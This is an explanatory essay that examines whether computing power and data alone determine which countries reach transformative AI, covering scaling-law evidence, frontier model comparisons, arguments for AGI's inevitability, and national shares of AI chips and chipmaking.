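# Whether Computing Power and Data Decide Which Countries Reach Transformative AI

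## The claim and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Developers produce the most capable AI systems by running vast numbers of calculations over vast collections of text, images and other records. Debates about which countries will reach transformative AI therefore tend to focus on which have the computers and the data, and some people think those two resources alone decide the outcome. The strongest form of the claim is that artificial general intelligence will inevitably emerge wherever large data and computing resources exist.

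Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), proposed a practical test for it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023). A machine qualifies if it passes a broad set of cognitive tests and people then look for ordinary mental tasks at which it still fails and find none. Legg has since split the term into grades, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do, while "full AGI" covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so forecasts of "AGI" can differ by that much depending on which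 grade they use.

AGI is defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effect on society. An AGI that very few people could afford to run might change little at first, and a system with obvious gaps in its abilities could still transform an economy. The distinction usually matters little when asking which countries will reach transformative AI, because someone has to build or obtain a highly capable system before it can change society.

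### Three readings

People who say that computing power (or "compute") and data decide the matter can mean any of three things:

- Sufficiency: a country with enough compute and data will get there.
- Necessity: no country gets there without them.
- Ranking: the order and timing of arrival follow the amounts that countries hold.

The strong form of the claim is that computing power and data are sufficient, so a country with enough of both will inevitably reach transformative AI. Neither of the other readings supports this. If every leading AI system so far was built using a huge computing cluster, that is decent evidence that such a cluster is necessary, but a country might still own one and fail.

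To be usable, the sufficiency claim has to name an amount and a date. If someone sets the threshold for "enough" afterwards, at whatever amount turned out to work, no event could refute the claim. The ranking claim needs some exchange rate between compute and data. Without one, nobody can say which country should arrive first when one has more compute and another has more data.

### What "alone" adds

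In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, Ben Buchanan gave policymakers the standard list of inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Machine learning systems, he wrote, "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". He used GPT-3, a text generator from the company OpenAI, to show how the three work in combination. Engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They devised an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and ran it for days on high-performance computers. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), an economic simulation of China and the United States, still compares the two countries under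 the same three headings.

The claim that compute and data alone decide the outcome includes two parts of the triad but omits algorithms. It also omits researchers, companies and governments, which were never in the triad. A defender can argue that an omitted factor follows from the other two, because methods and people will turn up in any country with enough chips and data, or that it makes no difference, because any competent method does about as well as any other. The claim survives only if one of these arguments holds for every omitted factor. Two countries with similar compute and data but lastingly different results would refute it, provided the difference came from something their compute and data had not brought about.

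### Who holds something close to it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the no-difference argument bluntly. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he told Patel that he still believes what he wrote in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which is that cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much and only about seven things do. The first is raw compute and the second is the quantity of data. The rest are the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as training grows, and two factors that concern numerical stability.

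I count at least three of those seven as algorithms, or close to it, so the list still includes the triad's missing part under other names. Amodei's hypothesis is also about models and doesn't mention countries. When Patel turned to China, Amodei said that governments will eventually get powerful AI, and that countries will reach the critical points at different times. He wants export controls on chips because he thinks the order can be changed. He also doesn't call the outcome inevitable. He gave a 90% chance to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and one reason he didn't go higher was that an invasion of Taiwan could destroy the chip factories.

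Legg gave the best version of the argument that methods follow growth in computing power and data. He told Patel that around 2001 he came to believe both would grow exponentially for decades. As they grow, a highly scalable algorithm becomes more valuable, so people have more incentive to find one. Once they do, computing power and data become more valuable too, which attracts more investment. He also said that good ideas are often "in the air", with several groups reaching the same result at about the same time.

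This is a good argument about the world as a whole, but it is weaker for any given country. Legg's reasoning makes it likely that someone finds the scalable algorithm, while the strong form of the claim requires every country with the resources to find or learn it. Legg's own forecast was also modest. He gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and expected further changes to model architecture.

Other technologists, like Amodei, limit their claims to models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This is a loose statement of the scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how error falls as models, data and compute grow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Why AGI Is Closer Than You Think* calls "brute forcing" AGI, with abundant human data and growing computation,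 the most likely path, which is a weaker claim than calling it inevitable. Neither text addresses which countries will reach AGI.

Officials do talk about countries, but they mostly claim that energy and computing power are necessary. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, argued in the National Association of Manufacturers' *Wright: We Need More Energy* that American talent and leading companies "won't matter if we can't deliver the energy". He added that more energy yields more intelligence, which is closer to a claim about how countries rank. Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee, quoted in the US Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, said that to win the race, "we need computing power and energy".

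Ranking also has many adherents. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Elon Musk expected America to lead for a few years. Gamepressure's *Elon Musk says the US must control chip production to beat China* quotes him as saying that the winner after that would be "a function of who controls the AI chip fabrication". IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, compares countries by their share of world computing power. Yet Bessent credits the American lead to private innovation and says that Chinese central planning of AI "will never work". He is explaining the lead by institutions, which someone who believed that compute alone was decisive would not need to do. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the countries hosting the data-centre buildout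 will shape the future of AI. They name capital and talent as assets alongside energy, and their financial model gives the most weight to how fast a country can get a data centre running.

Of the columnists, Khasru (2026) comes closest to dismissing algorithms as a factor. In *Why the AI future won't be decided by algorithms and chatbots*, he writes that the decisive contest "may not be over algorithms at all". However, he is writing about which countries capture economic value and influence, and does not discuss AGI.

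The strong form of the claim combines Amodei's low opinion of clever methods with Legg's expectation that methods arrive once they are valuable enough, and applies both country by country, as the officials do. None of these people makes the combined claim.

### What it means for a country to "reach" transformative AI

Reaching transformative AI can mean four different things, and a country can achieve one without the others. A company on the country's soil may build the system. The government may control it, meaning that officials decide who uses it and for what. The country may hold a copy that it bought, stole or downloaded. Or it may be able to run the system at scale, for millions of users or on thousands of tasks at once.

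A small example comes from 2026, when the US government had export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model built by the American company Anthropic. The Information's *Trump Lifts Claude Fable 5 Ban, Anthropic Preps Agent in Microsoft Teams* (2026) reported on 1 July that the White House had lifted them. For a time, the government had decided who could have the model, but that is much less control than the power to direct what the model does.

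*AI Sovereignty* (2026) proposes measures of national power that distinguish some of these senses. One measures the raw computing power a country has for running AI agents, and others count the frontier models it holds (models at or near the highest capability reached so far). Two sovereignty scores, from 0 to 1, measure the share of that power that comes from the country's own sources. A country that relied on foreign models and chips could have substantial AI power but sovereignty scores near zero.

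How plausible each reading is depends on whether the claim is about building a system, running it at scale, or holding a copy. Running a system at scale takes compute, so the necessity claim is almost true by definition in that sense. It is plainly false for holding a copy, because a finished model is a set of files that a country with no large data centres can store. The sufficiency claim is hardest to defend for building, which is the sense that "emerge" suggests, since a country that downloaded AGI would not usually be described as the place where it emerged.

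### Compute and data

Compute is computing power used for AI, and there are two ways to measure it: as a stock of chips, or as the number of operations that the chips perform. One arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"). To add up a mixed stock of chips, analysts convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated speed. An H100 has a rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a developer runs 10,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and gets 40% of the rated speed in practice, the total is

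10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers use compute for three purposes. Training compute is the operations that produce one model, experiment compute is used to test ideas outside the final training runs, and inference compute is used to run the finished model. A country that has enough compute for a single large training run but few experiments will have to get most of its methods from elsewhere. A country with little to spare for inference could build a powerful model and then be unable to use it widely.

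National totals are hard to compare because people count different machines. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, quoted by Li (2026) in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, puts the United States at 46% of "computing capacity" and China at 21%. Wu's figures presumably include a lot of ordinary computing. Access also matters. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) sorts national compute by the kind of access it provides, on the ground that a national supercomputer is no substitute for a private training cluster.

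Data are the examples a model learns from: text, code, images, recordings and, increasingly, practice tasks whose results a program can check. Their variety matters as well as their quantity. Amodei recalled to Patel that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly to other kinds of text. Generalisation came with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained instead on a broad scrape of the internet. A country's endowment is the compute and data it can use at a given time.

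### The steps from endowment to arrival

The claim that every well-endowed country will inevitably reach AGI depends on four steps: resources become capability, the resources belong to countries, the methods are available to all, and people and institutions follow. For the outcome to be inevitable, each step must be close to certain. If the steps were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41% of the time.

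The doubt about capability is that developers may be enlarging the wrong kind of system. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, says in *'We could hit a wall'* (2026) that if AGI needs a fundamentally different approach, no amount of growth in the present design will achieve it. Amodei answers that scale has now also brought gains in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward.

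Who owns computing power is less clear than national totals suggest. An Oxford University survey of cloud providers found that American companies operated 87 AI computing hubs, 63 of them outside the United States, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2025. It isn't obvious whether an American data centre in Malaysia counts towards America's endowment or Malaysia's. Amodei evidently cares more about who owns a data centre than where it is, since he would be glad to see data centres in Africa as long as China doesn't own them.

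Legg's remark about ideas in the air applies to researchers who publish their methods. When Patel asked in the same interview how Google DeepMind was training its new models, Legg said he couldn't say much, except that the company had its own tricks and techniques.

There is some direct evidence that people follow compute. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told the Times reporters that his best students regularly leave for the United States or Europe, where they can get the chips. Institutions may not follow compute in the same way. According to the summary of *Ben Buchanan on AI*, a late-2025 interview, Buchanan's later view is that a lead in compute gives the United States time, but that the advantage disappears unless the government builds up energy supply, enforcement and its own use of AI.

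Weather forecasting is a precedent. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of forecasting by computer, attributes America's early lead after the Second World War to a young computer industry, adventurous public institutions and a near monopoly on scientific talent. The United States still has a world-leading AI compute industry but has lost its lead in numerical weather prediction.

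## How training compute and data become capability

A country with chips and data still has to turn them into a capable model, and this step has the best evidence of the four. Most of that evidence comes from language models. To train one, a developer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the correct tokens. Developers call this stage pretraining and measure its progress by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

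### The scaling law

A model with N parameters that reads D tokens needs roughly

C ≈ 6ND

operations, where C is the training compute in FLOP. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which makes 6 in all. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in full for models of several sizes and found the shortcut accurate to within about 10%.

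The same researchers, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text can't be predicted with certainty, so developers can't reduce it. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, D. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

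Hoffmann and colleagues originally published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula with these values fitted them badly. Part of the poor fit came from rounding β to two digits. The rest came from averaging the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. The published confidence intervals were also suspiciously narrow, since they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. B is still very uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293.

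Developers use the formula to divide a compute budget between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built very large models, training each on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow equally, and they tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points higher than Gopher. So for about two years, two countries with identical chips and text could have built noticeably different models because only one country's developers knew how to split the budget.

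The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is compute. With the corrected values, ten times the compute lowers the best ratio by only about 6%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, however, that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users train smaller models on far more text.

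### A worked example

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With the corrected constants, the model-size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075. Adding both terms to E gives a loss of 1.974.

Now suppose the developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly, so that N and D each grow by √10, or about 3.16. The two terms shrink by these factors:

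- Model size: 10^(−0.348/2) ≈ 0.67
- Data: 10^(−0.366/2) ≈ 0.66

Both terms fall by about a third, to 0.055 and 0.049. (With the constants published in 2022, they fall by 32% and 28%.) But the total loss drops by less than 3%, from 1.974 to 1.921, because most of it is E, which developers can't reduce. Halving the rest takes roughly fifty times the compute.

If the developer has ten times the compute but no new text, the formula gives the lowest loss when all the compute goes into a larger model. The model-size term then falls to 0.037, while the data term stays at 0.075. Without new text, the loss cannot fall below 1.892, however much compute the developer adds. At least for predicting text, the formula gives the rate at which compute and data can substitute for each other, which the ranking claim lacked, and it implies that compute can replace data only up to a point.

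These figures illustrate the pattern and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The formula's constants depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula for C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and got an E of 1.87 and 0.353 for both exponents. Extrapolation is a bigger problem. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their curve bent slightly as models grew, and left the bend for future work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as the predicted run's compute moves further from that of the fitted runs. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments at fixed compute budgets stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, while xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate, more than 100,000 times as much.

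The general pattern has held up better than the constants. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, November 2026) discusses measurements OpenAI released of how well its models predict code they had not seen in training. The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, concludes that pretraining has not levelled off. The measurements are plotted by date, so the improvement reflects better methods as well as more compute.

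### From loss to capability

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better. The formula doesn't cover abilities such as writing software or running a laboratory, so nobody could have worked out from a fall of 0.053 in the loss which new tasks a model would manage. Researchers have to measure those abilities separately.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow compared eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, so their methods hardly differed. Their benchmark scores rose with pretraining compute regularly enough to extrapolate. GPT-4.5, which by this account used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, scored on or above the trend. So when methods stay the same, compute is a decent guide to benchmark scores. Benchmark scores are a less reliable guide to useful work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group gave six models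 real tasks from its own office in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

No formula gives the compute needed for AGI, because no one knows which loss corresponds to AGI, if any does. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the requirement from biology in a 2020 draft report. Her reference points ran from about 10²⁴ FLOP, for the computation in one human brain between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Developers passed the lower figure years ago, and people in the industry still disagree about whether anyone has reached AGI. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's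 chief executive, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it might have arrived with the previous model, with Astra, or might arrive with the next one.

The formula also covers only pretraining. Around September 2024, developers found effective ways to spend far more compute on post-training, the stage that follows, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The resulting "reasoning models" work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance to about a tenth. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. The tenfold figure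 is rough and varies by benchmark. Researchers count such gains as software progress and multiply training compute by them to get "effective compute".

Inference compute now affects capability too, because a model that reasons for longer tends to answer better. OpenAI sells a "Pro" version of GPT-5.5 that uses more compute for each answer. It scores 161.3 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 158.6 for the standard version, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. A country short of chips may therefore get less out of the same model.

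### When the largest training run did not produce the best model

If training compute alone ranked models, the largest run of each period would have produced the best one. In 2025 it repeatedly didn't. These are estimates from Epoch AI, with scores on its index:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 |
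| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

Training Grok 3 took about a hundred times as much compute as training DeepSeek-R1, yet the two scored practically the same. GPT-4.5 took nearly six times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 12 points less, well outside the margins of error. The comparison between Grok 4 and GPT-5 is weaker evidence because their score ranges overlap and Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative. Epoch AI bases its Grok 4 estimate on xAI's public statements and warns that these are often vague.

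Reasoning accounts for much of this. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 all reason before they answer, while GPT-4.5 and the version of Grok 3 in the table do not. GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Each earlier GPT was about a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern.

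Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply its new reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. Post-training a model of that size would have required many experiments and a lot of good practice data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. But the final training run is only part of the compute that a developer uses. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. These cases are therefore good evidence against ranking developers by their largest training run, but much weaker evidence against ranking them by their total compute.

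In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho calls total compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that greater efficiency can make up for having a tenth as much. Ho also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so a developer can evidently waste a large share of its compute advantage.

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship would return to larger training runs, and the prediction looks right. Brockman called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that Astra topped the index in September 2026 with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though Fable 5.1 was still better at software engineering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning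 and alignment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra chips.

### The arguments for "inevitably"

A fitted curve can show that more compute has improved AI so far. People who call AGI inevitable rely on broader arguments, and four texts contain the main ones. All four texts are about what AI researchers or humanity as a whole will achieve, so applying any of their arguments to a particular country requires an additional premise.

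"The Bitter Lesson" (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, argues that AI researchers should put their effort into general methods that can use more computation, above all search and learning. Sutton reasons that computation keeps getting much cheaper, and that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, such methods eventually did better than researchers' earlier attempts to build in human knowledge. This is advice about research strategy, and concluding from it that AGI is inevitable requires the further premise that these methods have no ceiling below human ability. Sutton's examples cannot establish that premise because each concerns a narrow task.

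The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in "A Better Lesson", that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere, since people still design the networks and prepare the data. For instance, the networks that transformed image recognition were built on the human insight that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. A defender of Sutton can answer that the insights that last are those that become more useful as computation grows. That seems right to a large extent, but somebody must still have the insights. Sutton himself doubted, in a 2025 interview with Patel, that large language models were the path to real intelligence. He argued that they imitate people and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions.

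**"The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020)**, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote after the release of GPT-3, is the closest of the four to the claim about compute and data. Its first premise is that a simple design, applied uniformly, keeps improving as it gets more parameters, data and compute. Its second is that predicting text extremely well requires the abilities that went into writing it. A model first learns letters and common words, then grammar, and the errors that remain increasingly involve facts, consistency and reasoning. The essay concludes that training pushes the model towards general intelligence, because that becomes the easiest way to reduce prediction error further.

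The argument is weakest where it infers that an ability will appear because it would reduce the loss. The last reductions take the most computing power and data, as the worked example showed, and a developer may run out of money or text first. A model might also achieve some of them by memorising. Gwern's best evidence against these objections was GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Later models have strengthened that evidence a great deal, but their training also included reinforcement learning, so they don't show that prediction alone is enough.

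The essay also contains a good argument against the claim that computing power and data decide which countries reach transformative AI. Gwern asked why Google Brain and DeepMind had not built GPT-3, despite having more money and staff than OpenAI, and answered that they did not believe in scaling. If that is correct, the best-resourced organisations of the time fell behind on this work because of their leaders' beliefs.

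The evolutionary argument holds that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence, perhaps soon, because evolution did so without foresight, and engineers have foresight and can copy whatever evolution found. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (2012). Their main worry is a selection effect. Beings who ask where their intelligence came from will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion trillion. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is therefore weak evidence about how hard it was to evolve.

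One reply to the selection effect is that crows and octopuses developed fairly sophisticated minds in lineages that did not lead to humans, so the effect doesn't explain those cases. Another is that some theories of how to reason from one's own existence favour the view that intelligence evolves easily. Even so, the argument supports the claim that transformative AI is possible much better than the claim that it will arrive soon. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that re-running the relevant evolution on computers would stay out of reach even after another century of exponential growth in computing power. Engineers will need shortcuts, and the argument does not guarantee that every country with a large cluster will find them.

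Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from "The Future of Humanity" (2009), is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease. If the conjecture is true and AGI is possible, as the argument from evolution suggests, then somebody will eventually build AGI.

It matters that the conjecture is conditional and gives no date. Bostrom also described two ways it could be false: a technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop it even though research in general continued, for example because they deliberately held back. A defender could reply that every capable country would have to hold back indefinitely. That reply has some force, but it only makes it more likely that some country will build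 AGI. The conjecture would still be true if one country built AGI and no other ever did.

### Routes other than large models

The scaling evidence concerns one family of systems, and some Chinese institutes are trying others. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, a CSET study, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) describe state-funded efforts to reach AGI through "embodiment", in which a system learns by acting in a real or closely simulated environment instead of from a fixed collection of text. They note that large models still receive a significant part of China's AI investment, but argue that better algorithms or different kinds of system may give Chinese organisations another way to reach AGI.

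Their main example is a "large-scale social simulator" in the inland city of Wuhan. An institute led by Peking University built it to model millions of interacting people, using data about individuals, groups and public services. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, believes genuine AGI requires embodiment. The Beijing institute he founded advertises its approach as "small data, big tasks". A second group, which includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei, is connecting AI to Wuhan's factories and services so the system can keep learning as people use it. Chinese institutions also fund research on AI modeled on the brain.

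If any of this works, a country might reach AGI with far less compute than the scaling law suggests, which would weaken the necessity claim. The computing centres in the study are small. Wuhan's AI Computing Center had 400 petaflops in September 2024, about the rated speed of 400 H100s if both figures count the same kind of operation. The city's projected total for 2025 was 30 exaflops, or about 30,000 H100s. The data would also be different, because a government that can feed a whole city's daily records into a simulator has information that a token count doesn't measure.

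There is little evidence that the simulator will work. Most of what Hannas and colleagues report about it comes from plans and from the people who run the project, and they recommend monitoring it but don't predict that it will succeed. The Wuhan effort also involves some scaling, since its computing centre hosts Zidong Taichu, a large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters. The Chinese systems near the top of Epoch AI's index, from Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, are all large language models.

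## Who has computing power and what it takes to get it

The scaling evidence is about models. Applying it to countries requires knowing how much compute each country has, which depends on what counts as having it. A chip can sit in a Malaysian data centre, belong to a company in Singapore, run models for a firm in Shanghai and still be subject to American export law.

### Location, ownership and use

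The best estimate of where the chips are remains Epoch AI's, which puts 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch can trace most of the world's supply through customs records because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The American share is growing, and reached 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

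*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave a fairly similar earlier estimate, with 75% of computing performance in the United States and 15% in China. That estimate came from a dataset of individual machines that covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, so the customs figures are probably more reliable.

China's share is smaller when computing power is counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Epoch AI calculated from the same data that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

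The 5% and 10% figures for China differ partly because the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. China had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, when the world total was about 20 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is another 660,000. Including them raises China's share from about 6% to about 9%, and differences in dates and methods could easily explain the rest of the gap.

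The two American figures, 72% by location and 71% by ownership, are similar by coincidence. The five companies have many data centres abroad. Other American companies, such as SpaceX and the cloud provider CoreWeave, also own chips, so the total American-owned share is higher than 71%.

Developers often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is nearly as much as China's entire stock, including smuggled chips.

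The same analysis finds that the five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is used for purposes other than building frontier models. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its compute to choose which posts and adverts people see. National totals therefore overstate how much compute is currently available for building frontier models, although a determined company or government could reassign a lot of the compute now used for other purposes.

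Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, and foreign data centres run Chinese models for customers with no ties to China. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread.

Most countries have little AI computing power of their own. In the Oxford survey of cloud providers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu found AI data centres in just over thirty countries. They classify this computing power by the country where it is located, the nationality of the cloud company and the nationality of the chip supplier. Many countries that host AI data centres depend on foreign cloud companies and chip suppliers. The survey covered only public clouds, so it missed clusters that companies build for themselves.

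A country can have legal control over computing power that a foreign company owns and uses. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The company would own and use the chips, but Congress could end the arrangement by changing the law.

The most useful measure for the claim about countries would probably be the compute that a country's developers can use and no foreign government can cut off. By that measure, China's position depends mainly on the chips inside its borders, and chips rented abroad count for little.

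All of these shares are based on chips' rated speed, but memory or software can make a chip run much slower than that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold. China's real share is probably lower than its rated share, because software for Huawei's chips is less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of their speed unused.

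### What it takes to make an AI chip

No country makes a frontier AI chip by itself. American companies do most of the design, which means deciding how many arithmetic units a chip has, how they connect and how fast they run. Nvidia is the largest of these companies. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. China's leading designer is Huawei.

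Nvidia then sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, which prints them onto silicon wafers. The more transistors TSMC can fit into a given area, the more arithmetic the chip can do. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI puts TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The densest process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines for printing circuit patterns, and export controls keep them out of China. Epoch AI doesn't expect a Chinese equivalent until after 2030.

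A chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which holds a model's parameters and feeds them to the arithmetic units. Without enough HBM, the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. Manufacturers build HBM by stacking memory dies. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes much of the rest. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding production, but Chinese HBM is about two generations behind.

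The last difficult step is packaging, because the memory has to sit right beside the processor and connect to it through thousands of very fine wires. TSMC leads in this work too. Wang (2026) reports in *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging* that a growing share of South Korea's chip exports now goes to Taiwan to be packaged.

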